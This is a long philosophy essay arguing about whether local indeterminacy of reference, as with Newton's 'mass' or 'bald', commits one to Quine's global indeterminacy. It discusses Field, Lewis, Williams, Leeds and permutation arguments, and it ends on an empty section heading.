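These cases may also call for different attitudes. In later work, Eklund suggests that a person might simply reject "14 is nice" but feel more ambivalent about a statement of an object's mass that is true of only one of the two quantities. The theory that truth comes in degrees, which some philosophers apply to "bald", does not seem to suit "mass".

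Eklund separates "rabbit" from the other cases partly because any acceptable interpretation of the language has to record that "mass" is unsettled, while no single interpretation needs to mention the indeterminacy of "rabbit". On Quine's view, several complete interpretations are equally good, and the indeterminacy of "rabbit" consists in their giving it different referents. Suppose two linguists interpret everything English-speaking physicists have written since Newton's time, and one takes "rabbit" to apply to rabbits and the other to rabbit parts. Both must still explain how the old word "mass" differs from the modern phrase "proper mass". Quine's indeterminacy can't explain the difference, since it affects both expressions.

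A Quinean could reply that "mass" also has two interpretations, one assigning it proper mass and the other relativistic mass, so no interpretation has to mark it as unsettled. Eklund thinks vague words work this way. He also allows that his four cases may be different sources of a single kind of indeterminacy, because philosophers have applied Fine's supervaluational method to all of them. In 1974, for example, Field applied it to Quine's indeterminacy.

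The reply does not remove the distinction, however. If we pool all the acceptable interpretations, "proper mass" varies among them at least as widely as "mass" does. We can find what is special about "mass" only by comparing interpretations that agree about the other words. This is a small-scale version of Lewis's contrast between the detective's new name and a whole vocabulary that gets its meaning all at once.

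Williams describes a similar problem for "bald". Supervaluationists call a person definitely bald if "bald" applies to him on every admissible interpretation. Suppose one of these interpretations swaps Yul Brynner with Mick Jagger, so that "bald" applies to Jagger and not to Brynner. A similar swap is available for every other bald person, so "someone is definitely bald" is false. "Yul Brynner is bald" is still true on every interpretation, because the swap also makes "Yul Brynner" refer to Jagger. This is a serious difficulty for supervaluationists who use "definitely" to explain why the sorites paradox is convincing. They can avoid it by considering only the ways of making "bald" precise within one overall interpretation. Williams does not press the objection, because it depends on a controversial account of vagueness.

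McGinn, in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, instead distinguishes a word that determinately expresses an indeterminate meaning, as "bald" might, from one that is indeterminate between two perfectly determinate meanings, as "gavagai" is. He adds that nobody could ask which of the two meanings "gavagai" expresses unless they were distinct and well defined. But this distinction doesn't separate local from global indeterminacy. It groups "mass" with "gavagai", because proper mass and relativistic mass are both exact quantities, and a supervaluationist would put "bald" in the same group.

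### Why remote candidates can leave truth alone

The permutation argument shows that a greater distance between candidates does not always leave more sentences without truth values. An interpretation on which "London" refers to Sydney can preserve the truth value of every sentence about London. The candidates for "mass" and for "tall" are close together, but "Momentum is mass times velocity" has no truth value on Field's account, and "Ana is tall" has none on Fine's if Ana is a borderline case.

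The two kinds differ in whether the meanings of other words are treated as settled. If "mass" stands for proper mass, "Momentum is mass times velocity" is false, because "velocity" keeps its usual meaning. Suppose an interpreter also changed "velocity" to stand for velocity multiplied by the Lorentz factor. For a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c, the new "velocity" would be 0.75c, and multiplying it by the mass would give the correct momentum. "Mass is the same in all frames" would also be true, so both of Newton's principles would hold. But "velocity is distance divided by time" would now be false. The interpreter could fix that by taking "time" to mean the time shown by a clock that travels with the body, but then other sentences about time would need reinterpreting. Field's account rules out the change to "velocity" because it treats that word's meaning as settled, whereas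 the permutation argument treats no name or predicate as settled, so the interpreter can always make the next change.

Some arguments for global indeterminacy rely on interpretations that change the truth values of sentences. The sceptic's interpretation of "plus" as quus makes "68 plus 57 is 125" false. Quine, too, thought that some sentences are true on one acceptable interpretation and false on another. But as *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* explains, he did not conclude that such sentences lack a truth value. He required every acceptable interpretation to make each sentence either true or false, and he had no further notion of truth, like Field's, that combined the results of all the interpretations. According to *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007), however, Quine claimed that the candidate interpretations of "rabbit" alone make no significant difference to which sentences count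 as true, though Evans's example of the white-footed rabbit is meant to be an exception.

### Two square roots and correlated indeterminacy

Brandom's isolated mathematicians, who write "/" and "\" for the square roots of −1, show on a small scale how reinterpreting one word can compensate for reinterpreting another. Each symbol could stand for i or −i, which gives four combinations. But the mathematicians accept that / and \ are different numbers, which excludes the two combinations in which both symbols stand for the same root. Choosing a root for "/" therefore fixes the root for "\". Field calls such indeterminacy holistic, and it is also known as correlated.

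| Sentence | "/" is i and "\" is −i | "/" is −i and "\" is i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| / squared is −1 | True | True | True |
| / plus \ is 0 | True | True | True |
| / times \ is 1 | True | True | True |
| / is the number we call i | True | False | No truth value |

The swap is harmless because the two roots have the same structure. For example, (2 + 3i)(1 + i) = −1 + 5i. Replacing i with −i throughout gives (2 − 3i)(1 − i) = −1 − 5i, which is also true. Nobody could swap 1 and −1 this way, since 1 is its own square and −1 is not. Only sentences that mix the two notations, such as "/ = i", lose a truth value, and no mathematician needs to settle them.

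In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field argues that our own symbol "i" must be indeterminate too, because it would be chauvinistic to think that we can single out one of the roots and the other community cannot. This seems to threaten the obvious truth that "i" refers to i. Field responds by extending the correlation to the word "refers". Whichever root an acceptable interpretation assigns to "i", it also treats "refers" as linking "i" to that root, so "'i' refers to i" is true on every acceptable interpretation even though "i" is indeterminate. But "'/' refers to i" has no truth value, because learning the word "refers" sets up no such link for a foreign symbol.

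Global indeterminacy is better identified by how far correlations between the interpretations of words spread than by the number of indeterminate words, which is already enormous because of vagueness. Correlations are common in local indeterminacy too. If density is mass divided by volume, settling what "mass" stands for also settles what "density" stands for. Fine's penumbral connections are another example, since any cut-off for "tall" also fixes who counts as "not tall". But these links don't reach far, and a person can make "bald" exact without changing "heap". Eklund remarks that a sentence's vagueness can be traced to a particular word in it, whereas under a permutation no single word is responsible. If "London" is reinterpreted to refer to Sydney, every predicate that is true of one city and false of the other has to change too. Bostrom takes this dependence to be the real point of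 Quine's thesis, more than any fuzziness in the meaning of a particular sentence.

Williams argues that extreme indeterminacy would also allow words to change their referents between occasions. If an interpretation only has to get whole sentences right, an interpreter can use one permutation for what people say today and another for what they say tomorrow. There would then be no fact about whether "Annie" keeps its referent through the argument "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female". Williams thinks that good reasoning requires words to keep their referents, and he rejects extreme indeterminacy for this reason. He sees no general reason why moderate indeterminacy should have the same result. Anyone who accepts only the moderate kind already thinks that something besides the truth of whole sentences helps to fix reference, and that further factor may also rule out such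 changes.

### Four tests

The table below compares five examples. For "rabbit" and "plus", it shows what would follow if the arguments of Quine and of Kripke's sceptic succeeded.

| Concept | How many concepts are affected? | How far apart are the candidates? | Are truth values lost? | Could the thinker discover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mass" | One, and those defined by it | Close: equal for a body at rest | Yes, for some of Newton's principles | Not before Einstein's physics |
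| "bald" | One, though most concepts are vague in their own ways | Very close: a few hairs | Yes, in borderline cases | Yes, by knowing the word and ordinary facts |
| "i" | One, and those defined by it | Different numbers with the same structure | Not in ordinary mathematics | Yes, by mathematical reasoning |
| "rabbit" | All | Different kinds of thing in the same place, or anything at all under a permutation | None under a permutation, few or none with Quine's candidates | Only by philosophical argument |
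| "plus" | Any concept, but one at a time | The same for small numbers, different for infinitely many others | Yes, for sums beyond those the thinker has done | Only by philosophical argument |

A thinker's ability to discover an indeterminacy has little to do with whether it is local. "Mass" and "bald" are both locally indeterminate, but Newton had no way to notice that his concept of mass was indeterminate, whereas anyone who knows the word "bald" can see that it has borderline cases. In Eklund's example, a competent speaker can tell that nothing in the use of "Kilimanjaro" determines whether Sparky, a molecule at the mountain's edge, is part of the mountain.

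Eklund adds that this knowledge is more limited than it seems. The speaker knows only that "Kilimanjaro" would have many candidate referents if there were many mountain-like objects that differed by a molecule or so. Whether there are such objects is a question for metaphysics, and some philosophers believe that there is only one. If they are right, the name has a single referent even though its use does not decide between possible candidates, because only one of them exists.

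### Cases in between

"Plus" fits neither kind neatly. Its candidate meanings differ more than two cut-offs for "bald" do, but less than London and Sydney. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any word, but he doesn't need to reinterpret the rest of the language to do it. The symbol "i" is also hard to place, because its indeterminacy affects very little but works in the same way as a permutation.

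Permutations can be large or small. Williams introduces the idea with one that swaps a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal and leaves everything else in place, so most names keep their referents. One can imagine a series of cases running from a swap of two square roots, through the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal, to a shuffle of everything there is.

Examples like these support Bostrom's view that indeterminacy comes in degrees. He proposes two measures. One is how wide a range of expressions can have divergent translations. The range might include only obscure statements in philosophy and psychology, theoretical sentences generally, or even some reports of observation. The other is how much we would have to change our notion of meaning to remove the indeterminacy. A small change would be to recognize that some expressions are ambiguous in unexpected ways. Quine's remedy, which makes meaning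 relative to a translation manual, is so drastic that Bostrom would call the result a new concept.

Bostrom also explains why the question can still seem to have a yes-or-no answer. If our notion of meaning needs only a minor repair, we say that we were somewhat confused about meaning and that there is no real indeterminacy. If it needs a complete transformation, we say that meaning in the old sense never existed. The amount of confusion varies continuously, and the boundary between the two verdicts is vague.

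This account is convincing about how many concepts are affected and how far apart their candidates are, but less so about the reasons for believing in each kind of indeterminacy. The case for indeterminacy in Newton's "mass" depends on two quantities that fit his beliefs about equally well, so it doesn't support candidates that fit them badly. The permutation argument, by contrast, requires only that whole sentences keep their truth conditions. If that is enough to justify swapping Billy with the Taj Mahal, it also justifies swapping any other pair.

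## Whether admitting local indeterminacy concedes the global thesis

Nobody came to believe that Newton's "mass" was indeterminate by swapping the referents of words. The belief came from the history of physics. Even so, someone who accepts it may already have accepted reasoning that leads to Quine's conclusion. Written out in full, that reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some concepts, such as "mass" and "bald", have no settled content.
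2. They have none because the facts that fix content suit several candidates equally well.
3. The facts that fix content suit several candidates equally well for every concept.
4. So no concept has a settled content.

The examples support the first two premises but not the third. Newton's beliefs about "mass" were divided between two quantities, and he could not distinguish them with his balance, but neither fact has any bearing on "rabbit" or "copper". The examples are also not a fair sample of concepts, because philosophers chose them for being unsettled, so we can learn little from them about how common indeterminacy is.

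The case of "mass" shows how many candidate referents the facts about a word's use can rule out. Newton's beliefs and measurements exclude temperature, volume and electric charge, and leave only two quantities. A follower of Quine will reply that they exclude temperature only if "balance" and "velocity" keep their usual meanings, but this reply relies on the permutation argument, which the case of "mass" does not support.

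The third premise can also be read in two ways. On the weak reading, every concept has at least two candidates, however similar. Vagueness makes this nearly true, and Lewis could accept it without accepting any indeterminacy he calls radical. Quine's conclusion requires candidates that may have little in common, so an argument from the weak reading to that conclusion is invalid.

A better version of the argument replaces the examples with the principle that if no fact favours one candidate over another, there is no fact about which is right. Anyone who applies this principle to "mass" must apply it to "rabbit" too. But the principle makes "rabbit" indeterminate only if no fact favours rabbits over rabbit parts, which still has to be shown. In his thesis on inscrutability, Williams denies that the arguments for this are perfectly general. He thinks they arise within particular theories of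 how language gets its content, such as the theory that an interpretation only has to get whole sentences right. A person can believe that "mass" was indeterminate without holding any such theory.

### What the admission gives away

Someone who thinks there was no fact about which quantity "mass" denoted can't dismiss Quine by saying that it makes no sense for there to be no fact about what a word refers to. She has already accepted that competent people can use a meaningful word for two centuries, and reason well with it, although it has no determinate referent. The dismissal is still open to someone who has admitted no indeterminacy, and Williamson's argument that every question has a determinate answer would support it.

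She also loses the defence that "rabbit" simply refers to rabbits and that no other fact makes this so. Nimtz notes that Quine and Davidson assume instead that facts about meaning depend on facts of other kinds. He finds the alternative unattractive because it makes some facts about meaning brute. If there were such brute facts, one of them could have settled what "mass" refers to. Anyone who rejects that suggestion for "mass" needs a reason to accept it for "rabbit".

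She therefore has to dispute the third premise directly, by finding something that favours rabbits over their parts. Many philosophers are in this position. Eklund reports that few philosophers think Quine's kind of indeterminacy is as widespread as Quine did, but that a fair number think it occurs to some extent.

### Field's extension of his method to "gavagai"

Field applied his treatment of "mass" to Quine's example a year later, in *Quine and the Correspondence Theory* (1974). He first had to change his earlier definitions, which let each word in a sentence take any of its candidates, whatever the other words take. This works when "mass" is the only indeterminate word in the sentence, but it gives the wrong result for "gavagai".

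Quine's speakers agree that a rabbit's ear is the same gavagai as its foot. Their claim is true as long as the interpreter's translations of "gavagai" and of the local expression for "is the same as" fit each other. But if the interpreter takes "gavagai" to apply to undetached rabbit parts and still translates the other expression as "is the same as", the claim is false, because an ear is not a foot. Under the 1973 definitions, the claim would therefore have no truth value, and neither would much else that they say.

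The solution is to correlate the candidates so that only matching combinations count as interpretations, and the speakers' answer is true on all of them. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field says that the 1974 paper contained both this idea and the idea that words such as "refers" can themselves be indeterminate, but that he had missed the "obvious point" that the two can be combined to keep "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" true. He returned to the subject in *Some Thoughts on Radical Indeterminacy* (1998).

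The method does not depend on one theory of truth. In a review of Field's collected papers, *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Fumerton reports that Field makes room for Quine's indeterminacy on the traditional view that truth is a relation between a sentence and the world. Field also makes room for it on the deflationary view he came to prefer, on which calling a sentence true adds almost nothing to asserting it. Field's work therefore shows that the logic of indeterminacy applies to "gavagai" just as it does to "mass".

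But the method starts with a list of candidates and works out which sentences are true. It gives no test for whether something belongs on the list. Field took the candidates for "mass" from physics and those for "gavagai" from Quine's claims about behaviour, and someone can accept the first list and reject the second while using the same logic for both.

The main change in Field's own views was not an example of the slide. According to Koons (2003), in *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, another review of the same book, Field began as a "hyper-realist", became a Quinean anti-realist and disowned his 1973 paper. He stopped demanding a physical account of what reference is because he came to think that truth and reference play no causal or explanatory role, a conclusion that does not follow from anything about "mass".

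### Whether the candidates must be named in settled words

One objection to inferring global indeterminacy from local cases is that people describe the indeterminacy of Newton's word "mass" by naming two candidates, proper mass and relativistic mass. If the terms "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" were as indeterminate as Quine thinks, it seems that nobody could say which two quantities "mass" was indeterminate between. Local indeterminacy would then require some other words to have determinate meanings, so the examples meant to support the global thesis would refute it.

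Lewis's example of a detective seems to support this objection. The detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" by a description in older words. If he thinks that a couple committed the murders, he can introduce "Jack" and "Jill the Slasher" together by saying what each of them did and how they are related. He could introduce larger families of names in the same way. Lewis remarks that it is tempting to go on to "the biggest family of all", the entire vocabulary. This last step resembles the others, but it leads to Putnam's paradox because no older words are left. Lewis finds no fault with introducing the single name or the pair this way, but he concludes that description can't be all that fixes reference.

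Quine's followers can reply that the words describing the candidates may be indeterminate in a coordinated way. For example, a permutation could swap proper mass with electric charge and relativistic mass with temperature.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "proper mass" refers to | proper mass | electric charge |
| "relativistic mass" refers to | relativistic mass | temperature |
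| "partially denoted" links Newton's "mass" to | proper mass and relativistic mass | electric charge and temperature |

The sentence "Newton's 'mass' partially denoted proper mass and relativistic mass" is true on both interpretations. So is "Proper mass and relativistic mass are different quantities", because charge and temperature also differ. To describe the case, a speaker needs words whose candidates stay matched and distinct, but a word can have more than one candidate. Lewis allows for something like this when he says that a new word inherits any indeterminacy in the older words that introduce it.

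Fumerton has an argument that seems to require more. He says that words represent things by convention, and that people can assign a symbol to a thing only if they can already represent it in some other way. If thought also represented by convention, there would be a regress, so something must represent without convention. Fumerton uses the argument against deflationary theories of meaning. It gives some reason to think that words depend on a more basic kind of representation, but it does not show that this kind represents rabbits rather than their parts.

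The objection from settled words therefore fails to refute the global thesis. But the reply to it makes it harder to argue from local cases to the global thesis. If the account of "mass" is true on the usual interpretation and on every shuffled one, it is true whether or not Quine is right. We would expect Newton's divided beliefs and his balance readings either way, so they are not evidence for Quine's thesis.

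A defender of the global thesis can give the same reply to any account of what ties words to things, which may make the thesis look stronger than it is. Lewis describes the debate as a game between a Challenger and a Respondent. The Challenger asks what makes reference determinate, and the Respondent describes some constraint on it. The Challenger then asks what makes the words of that answer refer determinately. If the Respondent repeats himself, he begs the question, and if he says something new, he faces the same challenge again. Lewis concludes that the Respondent can't win the debate but may still be right. His first answer may have been correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the very constraint they describe.

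### Leeds's denial that our own terms can be indeterminate

Stephen Leeds would block the inference from local to global indeterminacy at a different point. He grants that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that it makes sense to say this of terms in our own. If he is right, the third premise fails for every concept we now use.

Field thinks Leeds's reason is probably a disquotational view of reference. On this view, reference for our own names is more or less defined by the principle that if b exists, then "b" refers to b and to nothing else. The principle automatically gives "rabbit" and "proper mass" their referents. Other people's words refer only relative to a translation into ours. Calling the pre-Newtonian phrase "heavier than" indeterminate would then mean only that neither "more massive than" nor "weighs more than" is the best translation.

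Brandom's isolated mathematicians, who use "/" and "\" for the square roots of −1, make this hard to accept, because Field thinks it chauvinistic to call their symbols indeterminate but not our "i". Leeds might answer that "i" is no better than "/", and that only "refers" behaves differently, applying determinately to our terms but not to theirs. But that would make "refers", one of our own words, indeterminate. Field also shows that the question can arise within our own language. We could adopt "/" and "\" alongside "i" and ask whether / is i. There is no fact about that, and the obvious explanation is that both symbols are indeterminate.

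The disquotational principle stays true even if "i" is indeterminate, because the interpretation of "refers" varies with that of "i". Field warns that this does not refute Leeds. It shows how "refers" would be indeterminate if "i" were, but Leeds doubts that "i" could be indeterminate. If reference is nothing more than what the principle defines, it is hard to say what the indeterminacy would consist in.

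Field therefore explains indeterminacy without mentioning reference, using his model of how people regard an indeterminate question. A person who knows that −1 has exactly two square roots is certain that / is i or \ is i. If she also thinks there is no fact about which, she believes each to degree 0. On this account, a word is indeterminate because some sentences containing it are indeterminate, or would be if the language had more names. Someone with a disquotational view of reference can accept this account.

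Leeds thinks that when we call a vague term like "rich" indeterminate, we are excluding it from the part of our language that we treat as first class, and saying that it has no uniquely best translation into that part. Field doubts that this can work. A precise foreign term might also have several rough translations into our first-class vocabulary and no best one, and Leeds would have to explain why that term is not indeterminate too. Even if he can, his approach does not limit indeterminacy to vagueness. If we could say only that −1 has two square roots in the first-class part, with no name for either, "i" would have no best translation.

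Field's larger example is set theory. The usual axioms imply that there are too many real numbers to list, but they do not determine how many. They allow the number to be the smallest size above that of the whole numbers, the 817th such size, or almost any other. Field thinks the concepts of set theory are not determinate enough to settle which it is. Leeds objects that nobody can coherently use set theory while regarding its concepts as indeterminate. Field answers that regarding them this way affects what mathematicians do. Those who expect an answer will look for evidence about which size is correct, while those who don't will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that each possibility is worth developing.

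Set theory comes closer to Quine's thesis than "mass" does. On one approach that Field sketches, "set" could be true of any of the non-physical objects there are, so long as "member of" is interpreted to make the axioms true. The candidates would then have little in common beyond their structure. Field's reason is that little besides the axioms mathematicians accept determines what the basic words of set theory are true of. But people also see rabbits, chase them and point at them, so radical indeterminacy in mathematics does not spread to "rabbit" unless these interactions turn out to do nothing to determine what the word is true of.

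Field's test also shows what believing Quine about "gavagai" would involve. Shuffling our own vocabulary leaves no sentence of ours without a truth value, so the test detects no indeterminacy there. But suppose we adopted the foreign speakers' words alongside our own, as with "/" and "i", and asked whether a gavagai is a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part. Someone who agreed with Quine would believe each answer to degree 0, while most people would be nearly certain that it is a rabbit. Field has shown that Quine's attitude is possible, so Leeds can't dismiss it as incoherent, but Field has not given the majority a reason to adopt it.

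### Whether the global thesis defeats itself

Anyone who accepts the global thesis must state it in words, and by her own account there is no fact about what those words refer to. Nimtz illustrates how strange this is with the remark that Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever. If the thesis is true, the remark is as much about Mount Everest or Khrushchev's shoe as about Kelly, and so is the thought behind it. The question is whether a person can consistently believe this of her own words.

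McGinn insists that the rival meanings of "gavagai" must be distinct, and adds that if sameness of meaning were indeterminate, there would be no fact about whether "rabbit" means the same as "undetached rabbit part". This objection does not affect the permutation argument. Words with different extensions still have different extensions after a one-to-one shuffle, so "'Rabbit' and 'undetached rabbit part' apply to different things" is true on every interpretation. Quine's stronger thesis about the meanings of whole sentences is more vulnerable to it, because that thesis puts facts about synonymy in doubt.

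Another objection is that the permuted interpretations are constructed from the intended one, although the conclusion is that no interpretation is the intended one. Williams replies in "The Price of Inscrutability" that the argument doesn't have to identify a starting interpretation. It requires only the premises that some interpretation gets the sentences right and that, if any interpretation does, so does each of its permuted variants.

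The objection is stronger when the indeterminacy affects the word "everything". Suppose someone uses Putnam's argument from models to conclude that there is no fact about whether her "everything" covers a small collection of objects or a larger one. To compare the two, she must talk about the objects in both. Her "everything" therefore already covers the larger collection and cannot be limited to the smaller one. Williams considers this the most plausible example of an argument for indeterminacy that undermines itself.

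Indeterminacy in logic would be just as damaging. Koons points out that a sentence has finitely many symbols and a proof has finitely many steps, so if "finitely many" had no settled content, "proof" and "follows logically" would have none either. Field needs to say that the axioms of set theory leave a question open, and it would then be unclear what that means. Field agrees that he must protect arithmetic from Putnam's argument, and he tries to do so with physics. He argues that if time goes on forever, and no moment is infinitely many seconds from now, people can fix what they mean by the whole numbers by counting seconds from the present.

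Koons replies that "second" is slightly indeterminate too, and that a slight indeterminacy can grow without limit over an infinite series. Suppose that on some interpretation each second is 0.1% shorter than the last. Infinitely many such seconds would last 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000 ordinary seconds, less than 17 minutes. A moment half an hour from now would then come after infinitely many of them, and counting seconds would no longer single out the finite numbers. Whether or not Field can repair his proposal, the exchange shows that a global thesis that extended to logic would put its own proof in doubt. The permutation argument avoids this problem because it does not reinterpret "not", "and" and "everyone".

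Williams's argument that good reasoning requires words to keep their referents raises a different difficulty for the global thesis. If extreme indeterminacy leaves no fact about whether words keep their referents, then no reasoning is determinately good, including the reasoning for the global thesis.

Defenders of the global thesis could answer that every line of their argument keeps its truth value however the reference of its names shifts, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is still true. This is correct, but they can no longer explain why the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The usual explanation is that the argument has a valid form, but a valid form provides that guarantee only if the argument's words keep the same meaning throughout. On this account, the global thesis could be true even if nobody had a determinately good argument for it.

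Davidson accepted that reference is wholly indeterminate and saw no contradiction in it. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains that Davidson treated reference as a theoretical device for working out when sentences are true. For example, a language with ten names, ten predicates, "not" and "and" has 100 simple sentences that combine one name with one predicate. A theory that states separately when each of these is true needs 102 basic principles, including one each for "not" and "and". A theory that assigns a referent to each name and a condition to each predicate needs only 22.

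A theory with shuffled referents can be just as economical. If reference has no other role, choosing between the two theories is only a choice of method, and it is not alarming that no fact settles the choice. Williams thinks that whether the thesis can even be stated coherently depends on the accompanying account of meaning. Leeds, whom Nimtz quotes, drew the more drastic conclusion that "there is no such relation as reference".

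Many philosophers find the global thesis unbelievable. Lewis compares Putnam's argument to a proof that there are no people, which we know is wrong before we find the mistake. Williams replies that incredulity is a weak objection to someone who sincerely holds the view, and that a simple theory of what gives language its meaning might be worth some departures from common sense. He does not claim that the thesis contradicts itself, and at least in its permutation form it does not seem to. But its consistency does not give someone who accepts that "mass" is indeterminate a reason to accept the global thesis too.

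### If most of our concepts are like "mass"

The history of science suggests another route from local to nearly global indeterminacy. Physicists have in effect found that "heavier than" and then "mass" were indeterminate, and future scientists may find that most of our present concepts fail to distinguish things that theirs do. If so, anyone who admitted that "mass" was indeterminate would have to admit that nearly all our present concepts are too.

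This could well happen, and it would produce an enormous number of acceptable interpretations. If 20 terms each had two candidates that could be chosen independently, the vocabulary would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, interpretations. But each term would still have only two candidates, about as similar as proper mass and relativistic mass. Even an interpretation that differed from the usual one on every term would differ only a little on each.

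Small divisions need not accumulate, as small steps do in the sorites paradox, until the candidates for a word are far apart. Since Einstein, the candidates for "heavier than" have been comparisons of weight, of proper mass and of relativistic mass. All three rank ordinary objects on the ground in almost exactly the same order, because otherwise they would not fit the way people used the phrase. Later divisions can add candidates, but these must also fit that use, which rules out remote ones such as a comparison of temperature.

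The two kinds of indeterminacy would also need different evidence. Physicists had to discover that mass and weight differ, and each further case would need its own discovery. The permutation argument applies whatever scientists discover, even to the vocabulary of a complete and accurate science. Scientists can also remedy indeterminacy of the "mass" kind by introducing new terms. Physicists who use "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" no longer have Newton's problem. If Quine is right, these new terms are as open to reinterpretation as "rabbit", and no further vocabulary would help.

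## What could rule out the remote candidates

Someone who thinks that "mass" and "bald" are unsettled but "rabbit" is not needs a constraint on reference that new vocabulary cannot supply. It must exclude undetached rabbit parts as what "rabbit" refers to, and permutations on which "London" refers to Sydney, while leaving two candidates for "mass" and many for "bald". Philosophers have looked for such a constraint in real similarities among things, people's contact with what they talk about, the way words combine, how children learn, and conscious experience.

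### Lewis's answer to "just more theory"

Lewis denies that a whole vocabulary could get its referents by description alone, because it would then be too easy for a theory to be true. A consistent theory is true of some collection of objects, and any world with enough things contains a collection with the same structure. A theory could then be false only if it were inconsistent or got the number of things wrong, so something besides description must constrain reference.

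One suggestion is that "cat" must refer to what causes people to say "cat". Putnam replied that any such suggestion is just more theory. If people add the sentence "'Cat' refers to what causes people to say 'cat'" to their theory, an interpreter can make that sentence true too, by reinterpreting "causes" and "refers".

Lewis answers that Putnam has confused obeying a constraint with making a sentence about it true. Suppose on some interpretation "cat" refers to prime numbers and "causes" stands for a relation between numbers and utterances. The added sentence may be true on this interpretation, but the interpretation still violates the constraint, because prime numbers do not cause anyone to say "cat".

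Putnam's reply would be stronger if constraints on reference held only because people had adopted them, since people would have to adopt them in words or thoughts that themselves need interpreting. Lewis thinks the real mistake is to assume that constraints depend on being adopted, and that what people say and think doesn't settle how their words get referents. A constraint can hold even if no speaker has ever thought of it, just as people digested food long before anyone had a theory of digestion.

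Lewis also notices that Putnam exempts philosophers who claim a supernatural grasp of what they refer to. If holding the cat Nana can't help fix the referent of "Nana", it is hard to see how grasping her with a sixth sense could. This exchange shows that a constraint on reference is possible, but it doesn't identify the constraint.

### Naturalness

Lewis himself suggests, adapting an idea from G. H. Merrill, that the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making people's theory true against giving their words natural referents. The members of a natural class are objectively similar, but most classes are arbitrary. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things a more natural one than green things, and green things a more natural one than "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue after it. Lewis thinks fundamental physics discovers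 the most natural properties, such as electric charge. The longer it would take to define another property in terms of these, the less natural that property is.

Permutations do badly by this standard. To define what "is asleep" applies to on a shuffled interpretation, one must define being asleep and then add the rule that gives each person a proxy. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, accepts this as an effective reply to permutations in general, but notes that it can fail when a permutation exploits a symmetry. For example, swapping i with −i makes an interpretation no less natural. Someone who accepts local indeterminacy can welcome this exception, since "i" is one of the words whose reference ought to remain unsettled.

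It is less clear that naturalness leaves "mass" unsettled. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, argues that if proper mass is the more natural candidate, Newton's word determinately referred to it, contrary to Field's view. Relativistic mass is proper mass multiplied by the Lorentz factor, so its definition is longer if proper mass is a basic quantity. But physicists can also start from energy and momentum. In units where the speed of light is 1, relativistic mass equals the energy E, and proper mass is √(E² − p²), where p is the momentum, so relativistic mass has the shorter definition. For the body moving at 0.6c, E is 1.25 and p is 0.75, which gives a proper mass of 1. If there is no reason in physics to prefer either starting point, the two candidates are equally natural and "mass" remains unsettled.

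Lewis has another reason to leave such cases unsettled. He says it is vague how to weigh naturalness against making the theory true, and he expects this vagueness to produce moderate indeterminacy. A small advantage in naturalness therefore need not settle which candidate is correct.

"Bald" shows why he needs this. Perhaps "fewer than 1,000 hairs" has a slightly shorter definition than "fewer than 1,017 hairs". If every such difference counted, "bald" would have an exact boundary at whichever acceptable number had the shortest definition, even though nothing in how people use the word reveals it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz classes the epistemic theory of vagueness as a form of "magnetism", the view that some referents attract words by their nature.

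But if small differences in naturalness don't count, naturalness can't easily exclude undetached rabbit parts as the referent of "rabbit". Lewis concedes in a footnote that Quine's candidates seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". If a small advantage were enough to settle "rabbit", it might also settle "mass" and "bald"; otherwise all three words remain unsettled. Naturalness can still exclude Sydney as the referent of "London" while leaving "bald" vague, because permuted candidates are much less natural than the usual ones, but Quine's example needs a different constraint.

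### Williams's numerical interpretation

Williams also describes a plainly wrong interpretation that naturalness may favour. Take a theory with two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". Both are true if the only objects are the numbers 0 and 1 and "dog" applies only to 0. The logician Leon Henkin showed how to construct such an interpretation for any consistent theory in standard logic. The construction does not start from the usual interpretation, as a permutation does, so its description need not be longer than that of the usual interpretation.

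Williams applies the construction to everything that people regard as too obvious to question. If these truisms are compatible with there being only finitely many things, each predicate can apply to a finite list of numbers. The total length of the lists for the whole language is then fixed regardless of what matter is made of, while the length of the usual interpretation varies with it, because Lewis measures naturalness by definitions in terms of fundamental physics.

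Suppose the lists for the numerical interpretation take a billion symbols. The usual interpretation takes 700 million in a world where quarks are basic, and 100 million more for each layer of smaller particles below the quarks. With four such layers it takes 1.1 billion, so the numerical interpretation is shorter and would be the correct one. People in that world would behave exactly as we do and live among things that looked the same, but their word "rabbit" would refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. Nobody has compared the actual lengths, so for all anyone knows our world is one of them. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák 2022) treats this as a new kind of sceptical argument, because the rival is not a permuted version of the intended interpretation.

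The result would be worse than indeterminacy, because "rabbit" would determinately refer to the wrong things. But Williams directs the argument at the view that an interpretation only has to make truisms true and assign natural referents. A causal constraint would exclude the numerical interpretation, because numbers don't cause anyone to say "rabbit".

Williams considers several ways to repair the view. One is to count some properties from biology and other sciences as perfectly natural, which would shorten the definition of "rabbit" but require a much richer account of what is fundamental. Another is to say that some properties are more natural than others without measuring the length of their definitions, but then it is unclear how to compare whole interpretations. Suppose the ranking of three interpretations, from best to worst, is A, B, C for "rock", B, C, A for "tree", and C, A, B for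 "human". A does better than B on two words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none is best overall.

A third repair measures the length of definitions in English instead of in the language of physics. "Rabbit" would then be as simple as possible. But suppose the French use "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than the range English speakers call green. The English standard would favour green as the meaning of "vert", because English has a word for green and none for the bluer range.

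### Logical words and rival standards

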